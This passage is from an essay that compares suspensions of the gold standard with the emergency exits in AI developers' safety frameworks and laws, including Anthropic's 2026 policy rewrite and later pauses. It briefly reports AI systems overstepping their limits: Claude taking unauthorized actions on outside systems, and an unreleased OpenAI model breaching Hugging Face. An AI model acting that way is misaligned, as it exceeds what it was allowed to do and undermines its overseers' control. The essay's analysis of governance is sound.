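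Lenders may have preferred devaluers because they doubted that governments could maintain the old parity for long. This would fit Masson and Drazen's argument about holding on too long. Devaluers also often had less debt to repay, because inflation had wiped out part of it. In the 1920s, extra debt equal to 10 per cent of national income raised a country's spread by about 8 to 12 basis points, whereas Obstfeld and Taylor found no clear effect of debt before 1914.

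Some governments still thought that leaving gold would hurt their credit. Canada suspended convertibility in 1929, but according to Bordo and Schwartz, it did not let its dollar or prices adjust for two years because it worried about foreign lenders. It gave up a possible benefit of suspension during a depression to protect its reputation.

### Debt, empire and distrust of paper money

Marc Flandreau, Frédéric Zumer and a colleague argued in 1998 that debt was important before 1914 too. Gold discoveries raised prices around the world from the 1890s, which reduced debts relative to national income. A country that owed 100 per cent of its income would owe about 83 per cent if prices rose by a fifth. The same discoveries made it easier to join the gold standard. Spreads could therefore have fallen because debts were lighter, rather than because countries had joined gold.

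That study still found that gold reduced spreads by about 35 to 55 basis points. But in 2004 Flandreau and Zumer found no effect once they included a wider range of economic and political factors. Obstfeld and Taylor could not get all of the 1998 data, which covered some heavily indebted European countries, so they could not tell whether the choice of countries explained the different results on debt.

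Ferguson and Schularick's *The Thin Film of Gold* used a much larger sample, of almost sixty independent and colonial borrowers in London, and also rejected the view that being on gold made borrowing cheaper. Ferguson had earlier argued that belonging to the British Empire reassured lenders more than gold did, because they assumed that Britain would not let a colony default. Most British colonies were also on gold, so a study that doesn't account for Empire membership may attribute to gold a benefit that came from British rule.

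Obstfeld and Taylor tested whether belonging to the British Empire lowered borrowing costs and found no statistically significant benefit before 1914. In the late 1920s, however, membership lowered them by 89 to 146 basis points, far more than being on the gold standard did. The prewar sample contained only a few Empire countries, which weakens the evidence against Ferguson.

The studies so far mostly measure the risk of default. To measure trust in the currency instead, Mitchener and Weidenmier (2009), in *Are Hard Pegs Ever Credible in Emerging Markets*, compared weekly prices of paper-currency bonds with those of gold or sterling bonds for nine of the largest emerging borrowers between 1870 and 1913. Five years after a country joined the gold standard, its paper-currency bonds still yielded on average over 400 basis points more than its gold or sterling bonds, and investors expected its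 currency to fall by roughly 20 per cent.

This is strong evidence that joining gold did not make these countries' promises about their money believable. Temporary suspensions are unlikely to explain an expected fall of 20 per cent, though lenders might have wanted some extra yield even from a government that followed the contingent rule, since a war could interrupt convertibility for a time. The comparison cannot show whether gold reduced the risk of default, because the same government issued both kinds of bond. Bordo and Rockoff could therefore be right about default risk even if most lenders expected the currency to lose value. Their own work had found that gold had little effect on the yields of paper bonds.

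### Trusted because they returned, or able to return because trusted?

Suppose ten countries borrow in London, and lenders ignore whether they are on gold. Five collect taxes reliably and pay 4 per cent interest. The other five do not and pay 6 per cent. Reliable tax revenue makes it easier to stay on gold, so four of the first five do, but only one of the others does. The gold countries then pay 4.4 per cent on average and the rest pay 5.6 per cent. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that gold lowered interest rates by 120 basis points, but the whole difference comes from tax collection.

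This is the selection problem, and researchers can only partly correct for it. Obstfeld and Taylor allowed each country to have its own normal spread, which in effect compares a country on gold with the same country off it. This removes the effect of lasting differences, such as an honest civil service, but not of changes that happen around the time of a return. Argentina's spread fell by nearly 200 basis points between the 1898 re-election of Julio Roca, a supporter of gold, and the end of 1902. Argentina returned to gold in 1899, but it had also brought its budget under control a few years earlier. When France pegged the franc in December 1926, its new government had just reduced the deficit. In both cases lenders had good reason to be more confident even without gold.

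Cheap loans could also help a country stay on gold. Japan sold bonds in London or Paris every year from 1906 to 1915, and Bordo and Schwartz conclude that this foreign money kept it on the gold standard. Kramer and Milionis (2018) argue in *Democratic Constraints and Adherence to the Classical Gold Standard* that politics also affected whether countries stayed on gold. Lenders may have cared about the same political conditions for reasons other than gold.

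Another error understates the benefit of the gold standard. Lenders often expect a country to return to gold, so its borrowing costs start to fall while it is still off gold. The American spread fell by about 200 basis points as the greenback rose towards parity before the country returned to gold in 1879. A study that compares years on gold with years off it doesn't attribute this fall to gold.

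Obstfeld and Taylor describe their figures as the average benefit to countries that were in a position to adopt gold. They do not claim that a country in a worse position would have gained as much. To separate the effect of adopting gold from the effect of a country's finances, researchers would need to study governments that returned to gold for reasons unrelated to their finances, and such cases are rare.

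The gold standard could have improved a government's credit by restraining the government, or by showing lenders something they could not easily see, such as its willingness to raise taxes. A government considering a suspension needs to know which, because if lenders trust it mainly for following the rule, suspending the rule removes their reason to lend. If they trust it for its sound finances, it can probably suspend the rule without losing much credit, as the United States did while still paying its bondholders interest in gold. Many peripheral countries left gold when their finances were already failing, so they had neither the rule nor sound finances to reassure lenders.

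## What emergency exits do AI safety commitments contain?

Governments that left the gold standard could usually cite a war or a bank panic. The exits in AI developers' safety commitments are mostly meant for a different emergency, in which another developer builds dangerous models with too few safeguards. If careful developers slowed down while careless ones went ahead, the careful ones might lose a lot without protecting anyone.

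### The exits of 2023

When METR set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, it suggested letting a developer continue scaling (making its models more capable) past its own limits if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and would have to keep working with governments to limit scaling by every developer, itself included.

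The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and government authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. METR did not include the public in this list, but the condition is still demanding, because a company that tells a regulator its own work poses an immediate risk of catastrophe gives the regulator a reason to stop it. The people who made the decision would bear the consequences, as Obstfeld recommends. The condition may be too strict to be useful, because executives who don't want to make such a statement can rewrite the policy instead.

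The first version of Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, published the same month, contains a narrower exit. Anthropic said it could envisage "a substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities, and would present its reasons publicly as far as possible.

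This clause resembles the wartime suspension of the gold standard, since the emergency comes from outside and most people would recognise it. But Anthropic placed the clause in its procedure for amending the policy and did not promise to restore the old restrictions afterwards.

In a footnote, Anthropic accepted that better defences against cyberattacks or biological weapons might one day let it relax its safeguards. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it ruled out relaxing them in response to dangerous models from ordinary competitors. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, much as Sherman built up gold before the United States returned to the gold standard in 1879.

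### How Anthropic changed its position on rivals

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the emergency clause and reversed its position on competitors. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

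This exit was also in a footnote, and Anthropic did not mention it in the list of notable changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A 2025 revision kept the exit word for word, and it remained until the company replaced the policy in 2026.

The two exits rest on different arguments. In 2023 the case for loosening was that Anthropic's models might help prevent a catastrophe. In 2024 it was that the extra risk from Anthropic would be small, because the other developer had already created most of the danger. Several developers can use this second argument at once. Suppose one careless developer creates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and every other developer that lowers its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but if four developers lower their safeguards, the annual risk doubles to 4 per cent.

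Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. The company also promised to publish the new version before it took effect. This was stricter than what British ministers did when they suspended the Bank Charter Act, since they acted first and went to Parliament afterwards.

The 2024 policy also let Anthropic handle delays without lowering its standards. If the required safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving a model's weights to an isolated network. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete its weights if the problem was security.

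### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most detailed of the exits. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. In a summary, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
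- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

The full framework adds that OpenAI will share information to back up the last of these.

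The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, gives a recommendation, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

Suppose criminals try 100 times with each model to get help with a serious cyberattack, and succeed 60 times with a rival's model but only 5 times with OpenAI's. If they can use either model, they will choose the rival's. OpenAI could let the number of successes with its own model rise to 50 without adding much to the harm the criminals can do, and its model would still be the safer one. It could therefore meet all four conditions while allowing ten times as many successful attempts.

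If the rival then improved its safeguards until only 10 attempts succeeded, OpenAI would have to bring its own figure below 10 to remain more protective, but it would not have to return to 5. The clause also does not cover what happens if the rival withdraws its model. If the rival has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model because people will have copies, so the emergency might have no natural end.

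Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The critics have a point, because a developer that responds to competitors in this way lets the least careful of them influence its own standard. But people may not believe a promise to keep costly safeguards whatever anyone else does. They may trust the rest of the commitment more if it admits the exception, just as they may trust a promise to pay gold more if it allows for suspension during an invasion.

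### Exits that nobody has to announce

OpenAI can also take account of its competitors without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's dangerous model could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary decision, without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires. Outsiders might still notice, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

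Other companies have built similar flexibility into their rules. Meta's framework of February 2025 put a model in its most serious category only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already gave the same help, Meta's model would arguably not be in that category, and Meta would have no rule to suspend. In its framework of the same month, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many would have to do so, or who would judge.

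A commitment's credibility is harder to assess if the developer can consider its competitors' conduct when deciding what its rule requires, because it can then relax its safeguards while the rule appears to be in full force. By contrast, everyone knew when the Bank of England stopped redeeming its notes for gold in 1797, and the price of the notes then showed how much people trusted the Bank.

### What OpenAI did when its rule became expensive

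OpenAI's commitments faced a hard test in August 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, another model in development. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

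OpenAI responded mostly with pauses. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also stopped many tasks involving Astra until they could run under stricter security, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Monitoring took up about 20 per cent of the computing used to run the models it covered. OpenAI did not cite its clause on rivals, and no developer appears to have publicly invoked an exit of this kind.

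On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The release came 27 days after the company first said it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI followed its rule exactly. The framework required a halt, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development, and some Astra training continued under the new security requirements. This was consistent with the framework if OpenAI had by then specified a Critical standard, which the framework itself did not contain. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging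 Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

OpenAI therefore had to define the standard for its most dangerous models after building one that might need it. A company in that position can decide during the emergency what its promise requires, so it has little use for an emergency exit. OpenAI still deserves credit for accepting real delays when nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

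### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their published frameworks but puts few limits on changing them. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval or have to set an end date for the change. A developer could apparently weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model the same day and explain the change on 31 March. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, treats changes in much the same way.

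Under the Bank Charter Act, the Bank of England could not change the limit on its notes. To exceed it, the Bank needed ministers to invite the breach and Parliament to forgive it. A developer under the Californian law can rewrite its own limit, so it has no reason to suspend the limit or risk a fine by breaking it. The duty to publish a justification is still useful, because outsiders learn that the rule has changed and can examine the reasons.

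The law also applies only to what a developer puts in its legal framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. It has no exit for emergencies or rivals' conduct, and it covers smaller disasters than the older framework, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it does not repeat the promise to halt development of a Critical model. OpenAI could therefore probably suspend that promise without breaking Californian law, although a court might treat the two documents as one because the company describes its practices in both.

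The European Union's AI Act has an escape clause much more like the monetary ones. The Act requires checks before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Article 46 lets a national authority permit the use of a specific system before the checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the checks must be completed without undue delay. The authority has to inform the European Commission and the other member states, any of which can object.

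In an urgent case, the EU clause lets police or civil protection authorities start using a system without permission and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. British ministers took a similar risk each time they suspended the limit on notes. The EU clause changes only the timing of the checks, so the safety requirements still apply. It also does not apply to the separate duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

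The EU has instead relied on delay. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That year the EU moved the start to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. This resembles the British Acts that repeatedly postponed the return to gold, except that the EU was postponing a new rule. Companies had never seen the rule in force, so they had less reason to believe the next date.

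### The Pentagon asks for a waiver

In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree to permit all lawful uses. Officials threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, and to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

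The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic refused, saying that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could learn from data the government could legally collect. On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

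These limits concerned what a customer could do with a model, so they were separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Pentagon wanted them removed permanently, not just suspended during an emergency. The dispute matters here because a state sought to release a developer from a safety promise that the developer wanted to keep. Pitt did something similar in October 1797 when he refused to let the Bank of England resume gold payments.

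It also exposes a weakness in the emergency clause of 2023. Anthropic had promised to consult government authorities before loosening its restrictions, which would restrain the company if officials were more cautious than it was, but not if they wanted the restrictions loosened. The government can also penalize a developer for keeping a promise. Anthropic faced such a penalty, which encourages a developer to abandon its rule, whereas an exit cost discourages it from doing so.

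### How the exits compare

The table includes the expired exits. It also includes the power to amend a framework in California, because a developer can use that power as an exit.

| Exit | Trigger | Who decides | Public notice | Time limit | Duty to return | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model, 2023 | Others' scaling is too dangerous and other remedies have failed | Developer | Staff, board and authorities only | None | None | Admitting that its scaling is unsafe |
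| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency | Board, in consultation with government | Yes, as far as possible | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Board | Yes, in advance | None | None | Acknowledging the risk and lobbying for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Chief executive; board can reverse | Yes | None | Partial, if the rival improves | Public acknowledgement |
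| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others do not adopt similar measures | Company | None specified | None | None | None |
| Meta, 2025 | Model does not "uniquely enable" an attack | Company | None specified | None | None | None |
| Amendment under California's law | None needed | Developer | Within 30 days | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Public security, protection of life and similar reasons | National authority | Commission and member states | Limited period | Yes, the checks must be completed | Stopping and discarding results if permission is refused |

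The columns for time limit and duty to return are almost empty. Only the EU clause has full entries, and it does not cover frontier safety frameworks. The cost column is nearly as empty. Where it has entries, developers mainly accepted the embarrassment of making a public statement, which is a much weaker deterrent than a tax on each extra banknote or the risk that Parliament would refuse an indemnity.

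Developers gave more thought to when they might suspend their rules than to how they would restore them. Most of these exits would let a company lower its safeguards and keep them low without breaking its commitment. An outsider who saw a developer use one would have no date for the old safeguards' return, just as someone holding a pound note in September 1931 had no date for Britain's return to gold.

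## Was Anthropic's 2026 policy change a suspension or an abandonment?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy, without ever having used the exception it had written for dangerous competitors. The new version dropped the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind the company's models. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and it kept its existing safeguards, so people disagree about whether it broke a promise or only revised its plans.

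### What the old policy promised

The old policy matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with modest means and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic put them into effect in May 2025. It had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, and hoped to define them once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

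*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, the company would have to stop if the next set of safeguards was late.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to one of the thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold, along with the duty to show that the company had reduced the risks of a model that reached it to an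 acceptable level.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company aims to promote the second set of measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the old policy with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

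| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher levels, but never clearly defined | Recommended for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or release | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Plans for later safeguards | Requirements for each level | Public goals that the company may miss |
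| Reports | On capabilities and safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months |
| Who approves changes | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no rival soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at this level can make such a case, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

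Suppose Anthropic and four rivals are about to build highly capable models, and three of the rivals have strong safeguards. Anthropic need not delay, because the fourth rival lacks them. If the fourth improves, Anthropic has to match the safeguards of all four. Whether the promise applies thus depends on the least careful rival, and Anthropic judges whether the evidence is strong enough to show that it does. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell.

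If all five companies adopted this rule, two outcomes would be stable. In one, all five are careful, because each has to be when the other four are. In the other, none has strong safeguards, because the rule doesn't require any company to go first. The escape clause in the earlier worked example similarly had two self-confirming outcomes.

Part of the old exit survives as ordinary procedure. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must use its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This check is stronger than the old one, under which Anthropic had to consult the Trust but did not need its approval.

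### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Without such a request, the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.

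Other changes moved the thresholds. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Since version 3.3, the damage need only be comparable to the pandemic's, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must also be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which probably makes the threshold harder to reach.

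Version 3.4 of the policy clarified what counts as a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the speed of progress, but AI systems doing research kept it at its usual level. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement and a steady pace does not suggest that. This is reasonable, but the same threshold triggers the promises to delay, so each new definition also changes when those promises apply.

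The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board still approves them after consulting the Trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing for its share offering, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### The objections and the replies

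Anthropic mainly argued that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

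Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller defence the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some critics had complained that Anthropic let people think its promise was firmer than it was. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have taken the policy as a promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic had no right to change the policy, but a weaker one to people who trusted the promise, because the warning was in a footnote and, as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic did not correct the common impression.

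Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Admitting a high risk in a report and then justifying the release will not have the same effect.

Karnofsky doubts a lone pause would have worked this way. Nine months after putting the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models' biological risks were high. He expects a long period in which developers can't prove their models either safe or dangerous, and a company that paused during it might seem to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks meeting the old policy's next security levels could have required a pause of years. He accepts that pausing alone to raise the alarm may one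 day be the best option, but doesn't want to be committed to it in advance. His argument is strong against a pause of years, but much weaker against one of a few months.

People who distrust AI companies want firm promises because flexible ones leave room for excuses. Karnofsky replies that a badly chosen promise can also do harm. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put much of its effort into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its network. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it neglected many smaller improvements. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to pause.

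Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general. However, outsiders see the change and can only guess at the reasons. Bordo and Kydland preferred simple monetary rules partly because the public could tell whether a government was following them. The pressure on Anthropic's judgement was real, but an outside body that decided when a model had crossed a threshold could also have reduced it.

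Critics also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. The company answers that no established organisations do this kind of review yet. It has since gone further than the February policy required. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), evaluators from METR and two other organisations now work inside the company with model access similar to that of employees.

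Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic's case is better now than it was in February, because in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block both the release and the training of dangerous models. Williams and Freund also fear that other developers will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

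On balance they prefer the new policy, because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. As they see it, the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, invoked the exit, or dropped the promise openly. They reject the exit because it would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. But the new policy allows the same argument in a Risk Report, so the temptation remains. They do not consider a suspension, in which Anthropic would have set the promise aside and stated the conditions for restoring it.

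### Applying the monetary tests

Anthropic did not declare an emergency. The new policy describes the danger of pausing while careless rivals go ahead, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Karnofsky likewise did not think the catastrophic risk from current models was high. He described the rewrite mainly as correcting design flaws, and had been arguing for it for about a year.

Anthropic did not use its escape clause either, and by its own account it probably could not have. Bordo and Kydland's test requires the original plan to cover the contingency. Anthropic's plan did cover reckless rivals, but the company changed the rule before it had identified one.

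Anthropic also did not promise to restore its old commitment. The delay commitments come closest, because they would restore much of the old restraint if every close rival became careful. But they cover only the most capable models and have no date, and a single careless company could keep them from ever applying. Britain in 1931 and the United States in 1971 at least called their suspensions temporary, though Anthropic was more candid in making no such claim.

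The change was therefore not a suspension. For someone who read the old text as a binding rule, it was an abandonment, because Anthropic replaced its promise with a weaker one just as the original was becoming hard to keep. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts this. The promise required little of the company in 2023, when dangerous models seemed distant. By 2026 its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years.

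Someone who read the original policy as a revisable plan would say Anthropic amended it, much as Congress changed the gold content of the dollar in 1834. On that reading, the change should be judged by whether new information prompted it. Some of the information was new, most importantly the discovery that tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

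"Abandonment" seems the better word for what happened to the promise to pause, even if Anthropic had every right to change it. A parliament that repeals a law by the proper procedure still ends it. "Abandonment" does not fit the ASL-3 safeguards, which stayed in force. In Grossman and Van Huyck's terms, the change was only partly excusable, because careful readers knew about the footnote but many others thought the company had bound itself.

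### The pauses of autumn 2026

Anthropic then paused several times although no rule required it. After its models took unauthorised actions on outside systems, it halted work in some training environments while it improved monitoring and isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved around 150 product engineers to security and related work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

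On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a larger step, delaying pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next generation by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as intended. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

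Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic was separately holding back the general release of new frontier models. It had found that its classifiers, which detect misuse, were not good enough for more capable models, and would wait until they improved. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

These decisions look much like the old if-then commitments, since in each case the company held back a model until a safeguard was ready. The difference is that Anthropic chose the standard at the time and will decide when it has met that standard.

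The training delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of two to three days, partly because research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the model behind this estimate probably makes it slightly too low. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it while the world would gain very little time.

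Investors did not seem to mind the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that a short pause is commercially ruinous. The rise also makes the pause weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint were expensive.

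Voluntary restraint is in one way more informative than obedience to a rule. The Bank of England's caution before 1797 was partly forced, but nothing forced Anthropic to delay training. The delay therefore shows that at least some of Anthropic's caution never depended on the old promise. The delay also went beyond what outsiders expected, since Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

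That surprise also shows the weakness of discretion. If a well-informed observer could not foresee a pause in October, rivals and governments cannot plan on the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. A delay that nobody promised is also harder to check. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. The public has no way to tell, though the evaluators inside the company may.

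*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. One already resembles a rule. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. But Lifland estimates that keeping to the waiting period as AI took over more of the research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the six-week training delay. Anthropic has adopted the waiting period only as an experiment, so it could stop without breaking a promise.

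## Where does the comparison between money and AI break down?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of suspended monetary rules with AI safety commitments, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is an inference. The nearest work, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), proposes AI counterparts to six mechanisms from Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. One is a safety buffer that tightens when capabilities advance quickly and relaxes in calmer periods. These changes are part of the buffer's design, which is different from setting a promise aside and restoring it later.

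### Some harm is permanent

A government that restored the old parity also repaired some of the harm caused by the suspension. Someone who had kept a pound note since 1797 could exchange it for its full weight of gold in 1821. A developer that restores a safeguard does not repair past harm in this way. If thieves copied a model's weights while security was weak, or the company published them, the copies remain in circulation however strict the rule becomes.

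Restoring a rule also cannot undo the risks people ran while it was suspended. Suppose a developer's rule keeps the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent a month, and the chance rises to 3 per cent a month during a six-month suspension. The total risk over those six months is about 17 per cent instead of 6. Gan (2026) similarly argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a late pause cannot repair an earlier breach of a limit on monthly risk.

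But not every safety commitment guards against permanent harm. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, or carry out a test it had postponed. Monetary suspensions did permanent harm too, since people who had to sell greenbacks for 40 cents on the dollar in 1864 gained nothing from the return to gold in 1879. The difference in reversibility matters most for protection against theft and for the release of weights.

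### The promise has no price

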